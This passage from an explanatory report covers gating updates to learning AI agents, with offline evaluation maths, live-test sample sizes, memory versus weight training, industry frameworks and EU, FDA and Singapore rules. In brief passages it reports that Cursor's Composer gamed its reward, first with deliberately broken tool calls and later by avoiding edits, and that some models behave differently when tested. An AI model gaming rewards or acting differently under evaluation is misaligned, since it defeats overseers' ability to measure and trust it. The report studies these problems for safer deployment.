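An agent's checks can also be poor without any such incentive. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents managed autoscaling, which adjusts computing capacity to demand. In all eight conditions the researchers could test, the agents' own checks missed changes at a rate 30 to 80 percentage points higher than a general monitor did. These were changes during deployment, not proposed updates to the agents, so the result is only indirect evidence about gates. Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence when one of the self-editing models in their tests submitted an edit that cut its accuracy to zero.

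At the retailer, an engineer could propose the change, someone else could write the tests and keep some secret, and the manager responsible for refunds could approve the release. *CARE* and *AskALCF* both require human approval before a change reaches production.

Wang and Qi, of the software company Uniphore, would let some changes go live without human approval if the company keeps the old version and measures how well its automatic checker agrees with a trusted one. On their platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can go live automatically, but weight updates need human approval. This rule is more permissive about instructions than the usual staged sequence. Only the prompt edits went through a full test, so the stricter treatment of weights comes from the rule and not from an experiment.

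Their own platform shows why a company has to test its checkers. One checker was a language model that scored the variety of a training set from 0 to 1, with instructions to lower the score if a few tasks dominated the data. In the deployed setting, it returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. The staff had assumed that the checker worked because it always returned a score.

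A company can catch this failure by deleting the information that the checker should use and seeing whether the score changes. Wang and Qi also fixed the failure by telling the model to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The model did so in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording.

A checker that responds to the evidence can still make mistakes. On the airline tasks, a language model judge passed 10% of the failed attempts and rejected 21% of the successful ones. The retailer would need about 60 different failed cases, all correctly rejected, to show by the 3/n rule that a judge passes no more than 5% of failures.

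### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Suppose the current agent handled 1,000 late-parcel claims last year. It paid half of them at once and asked the other customers to wait. Staff later found that 60% of the payments and 90% of the requests to wait were correct, so 75% of all its decisions were correct. The candidate would pay 10% of claims at once and ask the customer to wait on the other 90%. For simplicity, assume that each version uses the same probabilities for every claim.

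Importance weighting estimates how the candidate would have done by giving more weight to the logged actions that it would take more often. If the current agent took action a in situation s, the weight is

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Each payment has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each request to wait has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Let r be 1 if the logged decision was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The estimate over n cases is

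V = (1/n) Σ w r = (300 × 0.2 + 450 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 87%.

The estimate could be too high by chance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore base the decision on a lower confidence bound. The company chooses a baseline ρ₋, such as the current agent's performance, and an acceptable chance of error δ. It adopts the new policy only if

L ≥ ρ₋,

where L is a lower bound on the new policy's performance at confidence 1 − δ. One way to calculate it is

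L = V − t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted results and t comes from Student's t-distribution. In the example, s is about 0.84 and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. L is then about 83%, well above the 75% baseline, so the candidate passes.

This formula assumes the average is roughly normally distributed. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that such assumptions make the bounds less conservative but weaken the guarantee.

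Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the logs to find one promising candidate policy and keep the rest for a single test of it. If a company tested two candidates on the same logs and adopted whichever passed, its chance of approving a bad one could rise from 5% to 10%. The method worked well in their three case studies, one of which used marketing data from a large company. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials. But the policies were much simpler than a language model that can write free-form replies.

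The method fails if the candidate often takes actions that the current agent rarely took. One example would be a current agent that had asked customers to wait on only 1% of claims, with the same accuracy for each action as before.

| | Current agent asks 50% to wait | Current agent asks 1% to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Logged requests to wait | 500 | 10 |
| Weight of each | 1.8 | 90 |
| Estimate for the candidate | 87% | 87% |
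| Lower bound | 83% | 43% |
| Current agent's performance | 75% | 60% |
| Decision | Adopt | Don't adopt |

Both columns show the same candidate. In the second, it appears to be 27 points better than the current agent, but it fails because that estimate depends almost entirely on ten cases. One more mistake among those ten would lower the estimate by nine points.

If the current agent had never asked anyone to wait, the logs would contain only payments, and the estimate would fall to 6%. Thomas and colleagues note that importance weighting underestimates performance when the new policy takes actions the old one never took. Underestimating protects the retailer from adopting a bad policy, but it also leads the retailer to reject good ones.

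The same error becomes dangerous if the retailer uses the logs to estimate harm. If the current agent has never sent order records outside the company, the estimated rate of such disclosures is zero for every candidate. The retailer should treat any action missing from the logs as untested.

Longer tasks make the problem worse, because the weight for a whole task is the product of the weights for its steps. If the candidate is twice as likely as the current agent to take each of ten logged steps, the task has a weight of 1,024, compared with about 0.001 if it is half as likely. A few tasks can then determine the whole result. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), which proposes a rival method, found that bounds of this kind stayed near zero in its comparison. It adds that a tight bound can take ten million logged runs. The retailer would need about 190 years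 to collect that many.

The retailer may also be unable to get the probabilities from a rented model. It could estimate them by running both versions several times on each request. Even then, the logs have to resemble future requests, and last year's logs may not if the carrier has since fixed its scanners. Evaluation from logs is most useful for modest shifts between actions that the current agent already takes often.

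### How small a fall a live comparison can detect

A live comparison avoids these problems because the candidate's own actions produce the results, but it takes a long time to detect a small drop in performance.

Suppose the current agent handles 96% of requests correctly and the candidate only 95%. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of seeing a fall when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of requests needed for each version is approximately

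n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of correct handling. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. With rates of 96% and 95%, n is about 5,300. If the retailer splits its 1,000 weekly requests equally, the test takes nearly 11 weeks.

| Change the retailer wants to detect | Requests for each version | Time with an equal split |
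|---|---|---|
| Correct handling falls from 96% to 86% | About 100 | Between one and two days |
| Correct handling falls from 96% to 91% | About 300 | About four days |
| Correct handling falls from 96% to 94% | About 1,470 | Three weeks |
| Correct handling falls from 96% to 95% | About 5,300 | Nearly 11 weeks |
| Harmful errors rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 18,500 | 37 weeks |

At ordinary volumes, a gate can catch large regressions but will usually miss small or rare ones. A one-point fall still adds about 520 mistakes a year. If the harmful errors are disclosures, the retailer may not want to wait 37 weeks to learn that they have doubled.

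An equal split also conflicts with a cautious release. If the candidate receives only 10% of requests, fewer customers use it at any one time, but testing for a one-point fall takes about 32 weeks.

The parallel run can be faster because both versions handle the same requests. Suppose that only the candidate is wrong on 2% of requests, and only the current agent is wrong on another 1%. The retailer could detect this one-point difference in error rates with about 1,850 requests, in less than two weeks. Staff would need to judge only the requests where the two versions proposed different actions. This works for one-step decisions such as whether to pay, but less well for conversations, where the customer's next message depends on what the agent said.

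Offline tests can be even less sensitive if the test set is small. With 20 test tasks, Wang and Qi could measure a candidate's success rate only to within about 24 percentage points either way.

### Moving lessons into the weights

A gate can also determine when lessons should move from readable text into the weights. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a support system that does this in two stages. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and proposes edits to the agent's instructions, its record of user preferences or its tools. The system applies each edit immediately and keeps it only if users' average rating rises by at least 0.05 stars out of five and the difference is statistically significant. If the edit fails, the model gets one chance to repair it, and after a second failure the system restores the last good version.

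The system also adds up the sizes of the accepted edits. When the total reaches a threshold, it creates training examples from the agent's work, gives more weight to those with high ratings, and trains the model on them. In the published algorithm, the trained model then goes straight into use, without a gate like the one the small edits have to pass.

Costa, a support engineer at Adobe, was the only user in the main study. Costa resolved an average of 50 tickets a month without AI and 120 in the first month with the tool, despite working only in the mornings that month. For performance problems, the share of tickets solved in at most one attempt rose from about 20% to 90% as the instructions developed. These gains are large, but Costa built the tool, used it and measured the results, and there was no comparison group. The paper doesn't report a separate result for training the weights.

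The ratings also probably couldn't identify useful edits. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, detecting a rise of 0.05 stars takes about 4,900 ratings before the edit and as many after it, at the same error rates as above. Costa reports 80 updates in about 300 sessions, or fewer than four sessions per update. High ratings at the retailer might also simply reflect refunds, as they did in Shao and colleagues' simulation.

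Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, instead test the trained model before they remove anything from memory. They group records of past tasks by skill. A skill enters training if the agent already performs it well or if the memory holds at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger model. The system then trains an adapter and tests each skill on reserved cases. Let W be the trained model's score without the memory, and M the original model's score with it. The records for a skill leave the searchable memory only if

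W − M ≥ δ and W > α,

where δ is the required difference, which can be slightly negative, and α is a minimum score. If either condition fails, the agent can still retrieve the records.

In a test with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, three of five skills passed. The trained model did worse than the memory at interpreting complex questions. It did better than the memory on questions with several answers, but didn't reach the 50% minimum. The records for both skills therefore stayed in the memory.

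Yang and colleagues then used new questions to compare four ways of removing records. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Treatment of the 600 records | Still retrievable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove those whose skills passed | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
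| Remove all eligible records after training | 13 | 66.8 |

With the check, more than half of the records could be removed with a loss of only 0.2 points compared with keeping everything (the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.2). The comparison used only one trained model, so retraining might give a different result.

Training also worked best alongside memory. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 82.1% of the time with memory alone, 85.1% with training alone and 90.3% with the full system.

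None of these scores measures safety. Yang and colleagues warn that their check doesn't establish safety, privacy or factual reliability, and that removing a record from memory doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Training would also give the retailer less control over outdated lessons. Once the carrier fixes its scanners, staff can delete a note about early scans in seconds, but if the lesson is in an adapter, they have to retrain the adapter or stop using it. The retailer should therefore train only on lessons that are likely to stay true.

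### When a person reviews every promotion

Nguyen and Tran (2026) describe a more cautious design in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*. An agent can propose that its task is complete, but a separate checker decides whether to accept the claim. The checker can read the work but can't change it, and it withholds acceptance if the evidence is weak or missing.

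Learning happens outside the live system. Reviews of finished work can produce suggested corrections, hints and procedures, but a person must approve each one before it becomes reusable guidance. A bad lesson can therefore affect customers only if the reviewer approves it. In Costa's system, by contrast, an edit takes effect first and an administrator may veto it later.

The case study doesn't show how often reviewers catch bad lessons. Of 1,800 completion checks with a known outcome, 1,791 succeeded, but only 17 of the recorded checks came from production. The records also contain no real rollback. Nguyen and Tran say they are not claiming better outcomes or proven reliability.

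The study gives an example of how false alarms can overload reviewers. A second checker, which ran in the background and could not block anything, marked 518 cases as blocked or risky. Only two of those warnings were correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take about 43 hours, and a reviewer would probably start dismissing warnings, including the correct ones. Nguyen and Tran kept this checker advisory.

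Too many proposals can cause the same problem. If the refund agent generated updates at the rate Costa reports, 1,000 requests a week would produce about 270 updates. The retailer could combine them into one monthly release to leave more time for testing, but if the release failed, staff would have to work out which of more than a thousand edits caused the failure. A quota like the one for memory drafts is probably better.

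### How approved changes add up

A company can follow its procedure every time and still end up with a worse agent.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely, as with the batches of 300 refund requests. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, a failed change goes back for revision with the cases it failed, for up to three rounds. The revision may also fit those cases without improving on others. The system reduces this risk by drawing a new sample of test cases before each cycle of changes.

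Choosing the best of several candidates can also exaggerate the gain, because the winner may have been lucky. In the airline experiment, the selected candidate scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to choose it than on new ones. The difference could be due to chance, and it didn't appear in a second set of tasks from retail. Wang and Qi still recommend setting aside test tasks that the gate never uses for selection. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results on any prepared test may not carry over to real use with customers.

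The chance of a mistaken approval grows with the number of gates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. If each gate has a chance δ of approving a policy below the baseline, the chance of at least one such approval over k gates can be as high as kδ. For 12 monthly gates at 5% each, that is up to 60%. Keeping the annual risk to 5% would require a δ of only about 0.4% per gate, and approving a good change would then take more data.

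Small losses can also add up, as they could for Fan and colleagues' household agent. Suppose the retailer releases a new version every quarter, and the share of requests handled correctly drops by half a percentage point each time. Detecting a fall from 96% to 95.5% takes about 40 weeks with an equal split, so a quarterly gate will probably miss it. After four releases, the share is down to 94%. A gate that compares each candidate only with the version in use, as *CARE* does, could approve all four.

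Comparing the new agent with the original would probably reveal the two-point loss within three weeks. The retailer needs a working copy of the original, which it may be unable to get if the supplier has withdrawn the model. It also needs test requests whose correct answers haven't changed. If the returns window has since grown from 30 days to 60, the original agent will wrongly refuse some customers, and the new agent may look better than it is.

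## How far published frameworks, products and law follow the sequence

Companies are often advised to widen an agent's authority in steps, but much of this advice includes little about the order in which the agent should learn. Two published frameworks put stored lessons before training, and only one gives ease of reversal as a reason. Cursor, however, retrains a model on data from live use several times a day. The European Union's rules on AI systems that keep learning don't rank memory and weights.

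### What the frameworks put in stages

The Auton framework, by Cao and colleagues at Snap, divides learning into stages. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) divides both learning and authority into stages. Zheng and colleagues do this only for authority, as does *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026).

| Framework | Steps in authority | Steps in learning | Trial results |
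|---|---|---|---|
| Auton (Snap) | None; fixed rules limit actions | Stored lessons, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | None for the three levels |
| Digital Apprentice (Pheo, a vendor) | Observe, practise, draft, act alone | Stored corrections, then model training | A small pilot of answer quality |
| Capability and permission grades (ExxonMobil) | Five permission grades | None | Two systems in use, no outcome figures |
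| Three-Pillar (Stanford and Inquiryon, a company) | Assisted, collaborative, supervised, governed | None | An illustration only |

In the Three-Pillar framework, an agent moves from giving advice to acting within set policies as it shows that it is reliable and safe. Cheng and colleagues don't specify a failure rate for any stage. They illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, and say the example isn't an empirical evaluation.

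A permission scheme that ignores learning can go out of date. Reviewers might grade the refund agent's permissions in March, but by June its behaviour could depend on hundreds of notes they have never seen. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence, and that the problem is more serious for agents that learn or modify themselves during deployment. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that organisations concerned with learning could add more capability levels.

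In *Decision 6*, an article from the consultancy Bain, Elk, Whitten and colleagues advise companies to start shared memory immediately. They use Chase's division into model, harness and context, and tell companies to concentrate on the harness and context. They want every agent to collect feedback from its first day and to draw on a memory shared by all the company's agents. They ask for explicit policies on what agents may write and who may read it, but they include no initial period without learning.

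Their main reason is competitive advantage, and their evidence is company anecdotes. In one, Shopify ran 400 automated experiments on a process it already considered well optimised and found one meaningful gain. If all 400 changes had been useless, a gate with a 5% false-pass rate would have let about 20 through.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for agents, reports that many production systems use skills written by people, because these are easier to validate and to hold someone accountable for. Adding a skill that works as a standing instruction counts as a policy change in the staged sequence, so people make these policy changes by hand, whether or not the agent has a memory.

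### Auton's three levels of learning

Cao and colleagues order their levels by how permanent the change is and how much computing it needs. At the first level, the agent records a lesson after a failure and retrieves it for similar tasks, as the refund agent does with its carrier note.

The second level is fine-tuning on the agent's own successes. The refund agent might attempt each of last year's late-parcel claims several times, while a checker compares the answers with the delivery records and keeps only the correct attempts. Training then minimises

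L = −Σ log π(z, a | s),

where s is the situation, z the agent's written reasoning, a the action it took, and the sum runs over the attempts that passed. A lower L means that the model is more likely to reason and act as it did in those attempts. After training, it may reach in one pass an answer that previously took several tries.

At the third level, reinforcement learning lets the agent discover strategies that appear in none of the examples, such as checking a cache before it queries a database. The reward for an attempt is

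R = R_outcome + λ Σ R_process,

where R_outcome scores the result, R_process scores each step of the reasoning, and λ sets how much the steps count.

Each level also produces data for the next, since the lessons from the first become training material for the second. This is a practical reason for the order, but mistakes in memory can then end up in the weights. The checker at the second level removes attempts with wrong answers, but it would keep one in which the agent skipped an identity check and happened to refund the right person.

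The order itself isn't a safety measure in Auton. Its safety rules apply at all three levels and give every forbidden action a probability of zero. The software divides the probability of each permitted action by the total for all permitted actions:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summed over permitted actions b.

Suppose the model would pay within the cap 60% of the time, ask the customer to wait 20%, and try to exceed the cap 20%. After the adjustment, it pays within the cap 75% of the time and asks the customer to wait 25%. The adjustment prevents only errors that the rules can detect, so a $90 refund to the wrong customer named John would still go through.

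### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja come closest to the full sequence. Their employer, Pheo, is developing the system they describe, which grants authority separately for each skill. The refund agent might label requests alone while a clerk still approves its payments. For each skill, the agent first observes people at work, then practises on drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then prepares actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

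After the observation period, the first promotion only needs a person's authorisation. Later promotions also depend on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a fixed batch of work. The rate must be lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a set limit. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs must also reach a minimum quality score. Once these conditions are met, a person must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when quality falls.

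Suppose clerks correct 9, 8, 6 and 4 of the refund agent's outputs in four batches of 100, and the limit is 5%. The agent qualifies, because 4% is below both 9% and the limit. But with four corrections in only 100 outputs, its true correction rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. The comparison between batches is also unreliable, because an agent whose true rate stayed at 5% would appear to improve about 43% of the time by chance. Presumably by oversight, the rule also excludes an agent that needs no corrections in any batch, because its rate can't fall below zero.

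A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend that the company periodically plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Weber and Taneja divide learning into two phases. In the first, the system stores each correction as a preferred answer paired with a rejected one, and retrieves relevant pairs for later requests. The agent can adapt within hours without any change to the model. In the second, the company can train the model on these preferences once enough statistically significant ones have accumulated. Tests block any update that lowers quality. They leave the thresholds for starting the second phase to future work.

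They call the first phase fully reversible. This claim is more plausible here than for an agent that writes its own lessons, because people supply many of the corrections. But the system also creates pairs automatically from a scorer's ranking of several candidate answers. In the pilot, each automatic pair had a weight of 0.35 and each human correction a weight of 1. If the agent drafts four answers and the scorer rejects three, the three automatic pairs together weigh 1.05, slightly more than a person's correction of the fourth. A faulty scorer could therefore influence later training as much as the human reviewer does.

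The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a language model scored the answers. The average quality score was 0.717 out of 1 with plain retrieval and 0.957 after the system turned a professional's past work into explicit guidance on method and style. When the requests were on a new topic, the average fell to 0.930. Switching to a method that combines several draft answers raised it back to 0.957.

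Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The judge also scored how well each answer fitted the professional's method, so guidance on that method would likely raise the score. More importantly for the staged sequence, the pilot didn't test promotions or model training.

### Reasons for memory first that aren't about safety

A company might update memory first simply because it uses a supplier's closed model and can't train it. Some suppliers offer fine-tuning as a service, but customers can train only the models and use only the methods that the supplier allows.

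Cost is another reason, and the one Cao and colleagues emphasise. Writing a note takes one extra model call, while training requires prepared examples, specialised hardware or a paid service, and people who know how to use them.

The retailer can also reuse its notes with a new model if the supplier withdraws the current one, whereas an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. The retailer should still test the notes with the new model, which may respond to them differently.

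Data rights can restrict training as well. A customer who sends a retailer a photo of a broken vase may have agreed to its use in settling her claim, but not to a supplier training a model on it. Weber and Taneja warn that even recording professionals' conversations for an agent to learn from raises questions of consent and confidentiality. Memory raises the same questions, but staff can erase a customer's data from an agent's notes far more easily than from trained weights.

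For these reasons, a company might start with memory even if memory were the more dangerous choice, so the popularity of memory-based learning is weak evidence that it is safer. Most of these reasons would weaken if training became cheap and every supplier allowed it, but the argument that memory is safer because a note has limited reach would not.

### Products that retrain every few hours

Cursor does the opposite of training last. Its Tab model learns by reinforcement from the suggestions that users accept or reject. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

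0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

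Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has more authority than Tab because it can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests on the new version. It releases that version if the tests show no significant regression.

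In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. None of them measures whether the agent still refuses harmful requests.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it didn't write. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

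Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when the agent fails to do its job. That is plausible for programmers, who want working code, but less convincing for refunds, because customers may not report money they receive by mistake.

The retailer's refund agent also handles too few requests to train this way. It receives only about 30 in five hours, and Cursor says that its own training signal is noisy and needs large batches. Programmers usually respond to an edit within an hour and can revert it, while the retailer may take days to discover a wrong payment. Cursor's experience suggests that frequent training can work under favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence that this would work for agents whose mistakes are slow to appear or hard to undo.

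Other companies can train models if they start from open weights. Cursor says in *Composer 2.5* that it built the product on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes several major updates and the use of reinforcement learning for a feature similar to Tab.

### European rules on systems that keep learning

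The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in employment, education and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a system the same retailer used to rank job applicants would be.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

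Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and address any that remain.

Suppose the retailer's hiring agent stores the note "Applicants who live nearby stay longer" and starts ranking local applicants higher. The retailer hires more of them, so its records contain more local employees who stayed, and the agent finds more support for its note. Retraining on the same records could create the same loop. The article doesn't distinguish between loops caused by stored notes and those caused by retraining, and doesn't say which method a developer should use to prevent them.

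Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. But if a system continues to learn after release, a change to it isn't a substantial modification if the provider, usually the company that developed it, determined the change in advance and the original assessment covered it, according to the Commission's *Recital 128* page.

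*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, gives a similar hiring example. A retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants, then also uses it to assess employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series.

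Routine retraining is a harder case. If the retailer retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications, its accuracy for different demographic groups may change slightly. The provider could have planned for this by stating how often the system would be retrained, on what data, and how much its accuracy could change for any group. CERRE notes that even planned learning could create new risks if it changes the system beyond the limits of the original risk assessment.

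An agent's notes would probably count as learning under the Act, since the recital describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. But predicting what an agent will write may be harder than planning a quarterly retraining, so an unrestricted memory could fit the exception less well than scheduled training, even though staff can read the notes. A provider could improve its case by specifying which kinds of notes the agent may store and which requests may retrieve them.

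The size of a change can matter too. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If regulators apply the same principle to AI, a memory note that affects only a small part of a system's behavior could need less new testing than new weights. CERRE also lists changes that may alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning, new tools, revised instructions and weaker human oversight, but doesn't rank them by safety.

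The Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release. According to a recital published in the AI Act Explorer, one reason is that monitoring helps providers deal sooner with new risks from systems that keep learning.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

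In one of CERRE's examples, written for European law, a hospital uses a system to estimate each patient's risk of death or serious complications after surgery. The developer updates it with data from a larger and more recent group of patients, and its accuracy improves for elderly people. A change plan covers this update. Under an FDA plan, the developer might have to show, on cases reserved for testing, that accuracy hadn't fallen for any age group. If the developer wanted the system to diagnose a new disease, it would need a separate submission.

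But the hospital also feeds the risk scores into a second system that suggests anaesthetic doses and a third that monitors patients for deterioration after surgery. The third system sounds fewer alarms for patients rated low-risk, so if the update changes who is rated low-risk, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The same could happen at the retailer if another agent relied on the refund agent's assessment of which customers were trustworthy. A change plan should therefore include tests of the systems that use the updated system's output.

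### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what their agents can reach, require human approval at important points, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. These steps concern what an agent may do and how widely a company deploys it. Weber and Taneja describe the framework as high-level and offer their own promotion criteria to fill in the detail.

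Singapore recommends staged deployment. The EU requires control of later changes to high-risk systems, and the US FDA lets device makers get approval for later changes in advance. No rule found so far in the three jurisdictions requires companies to update memory before model weights.
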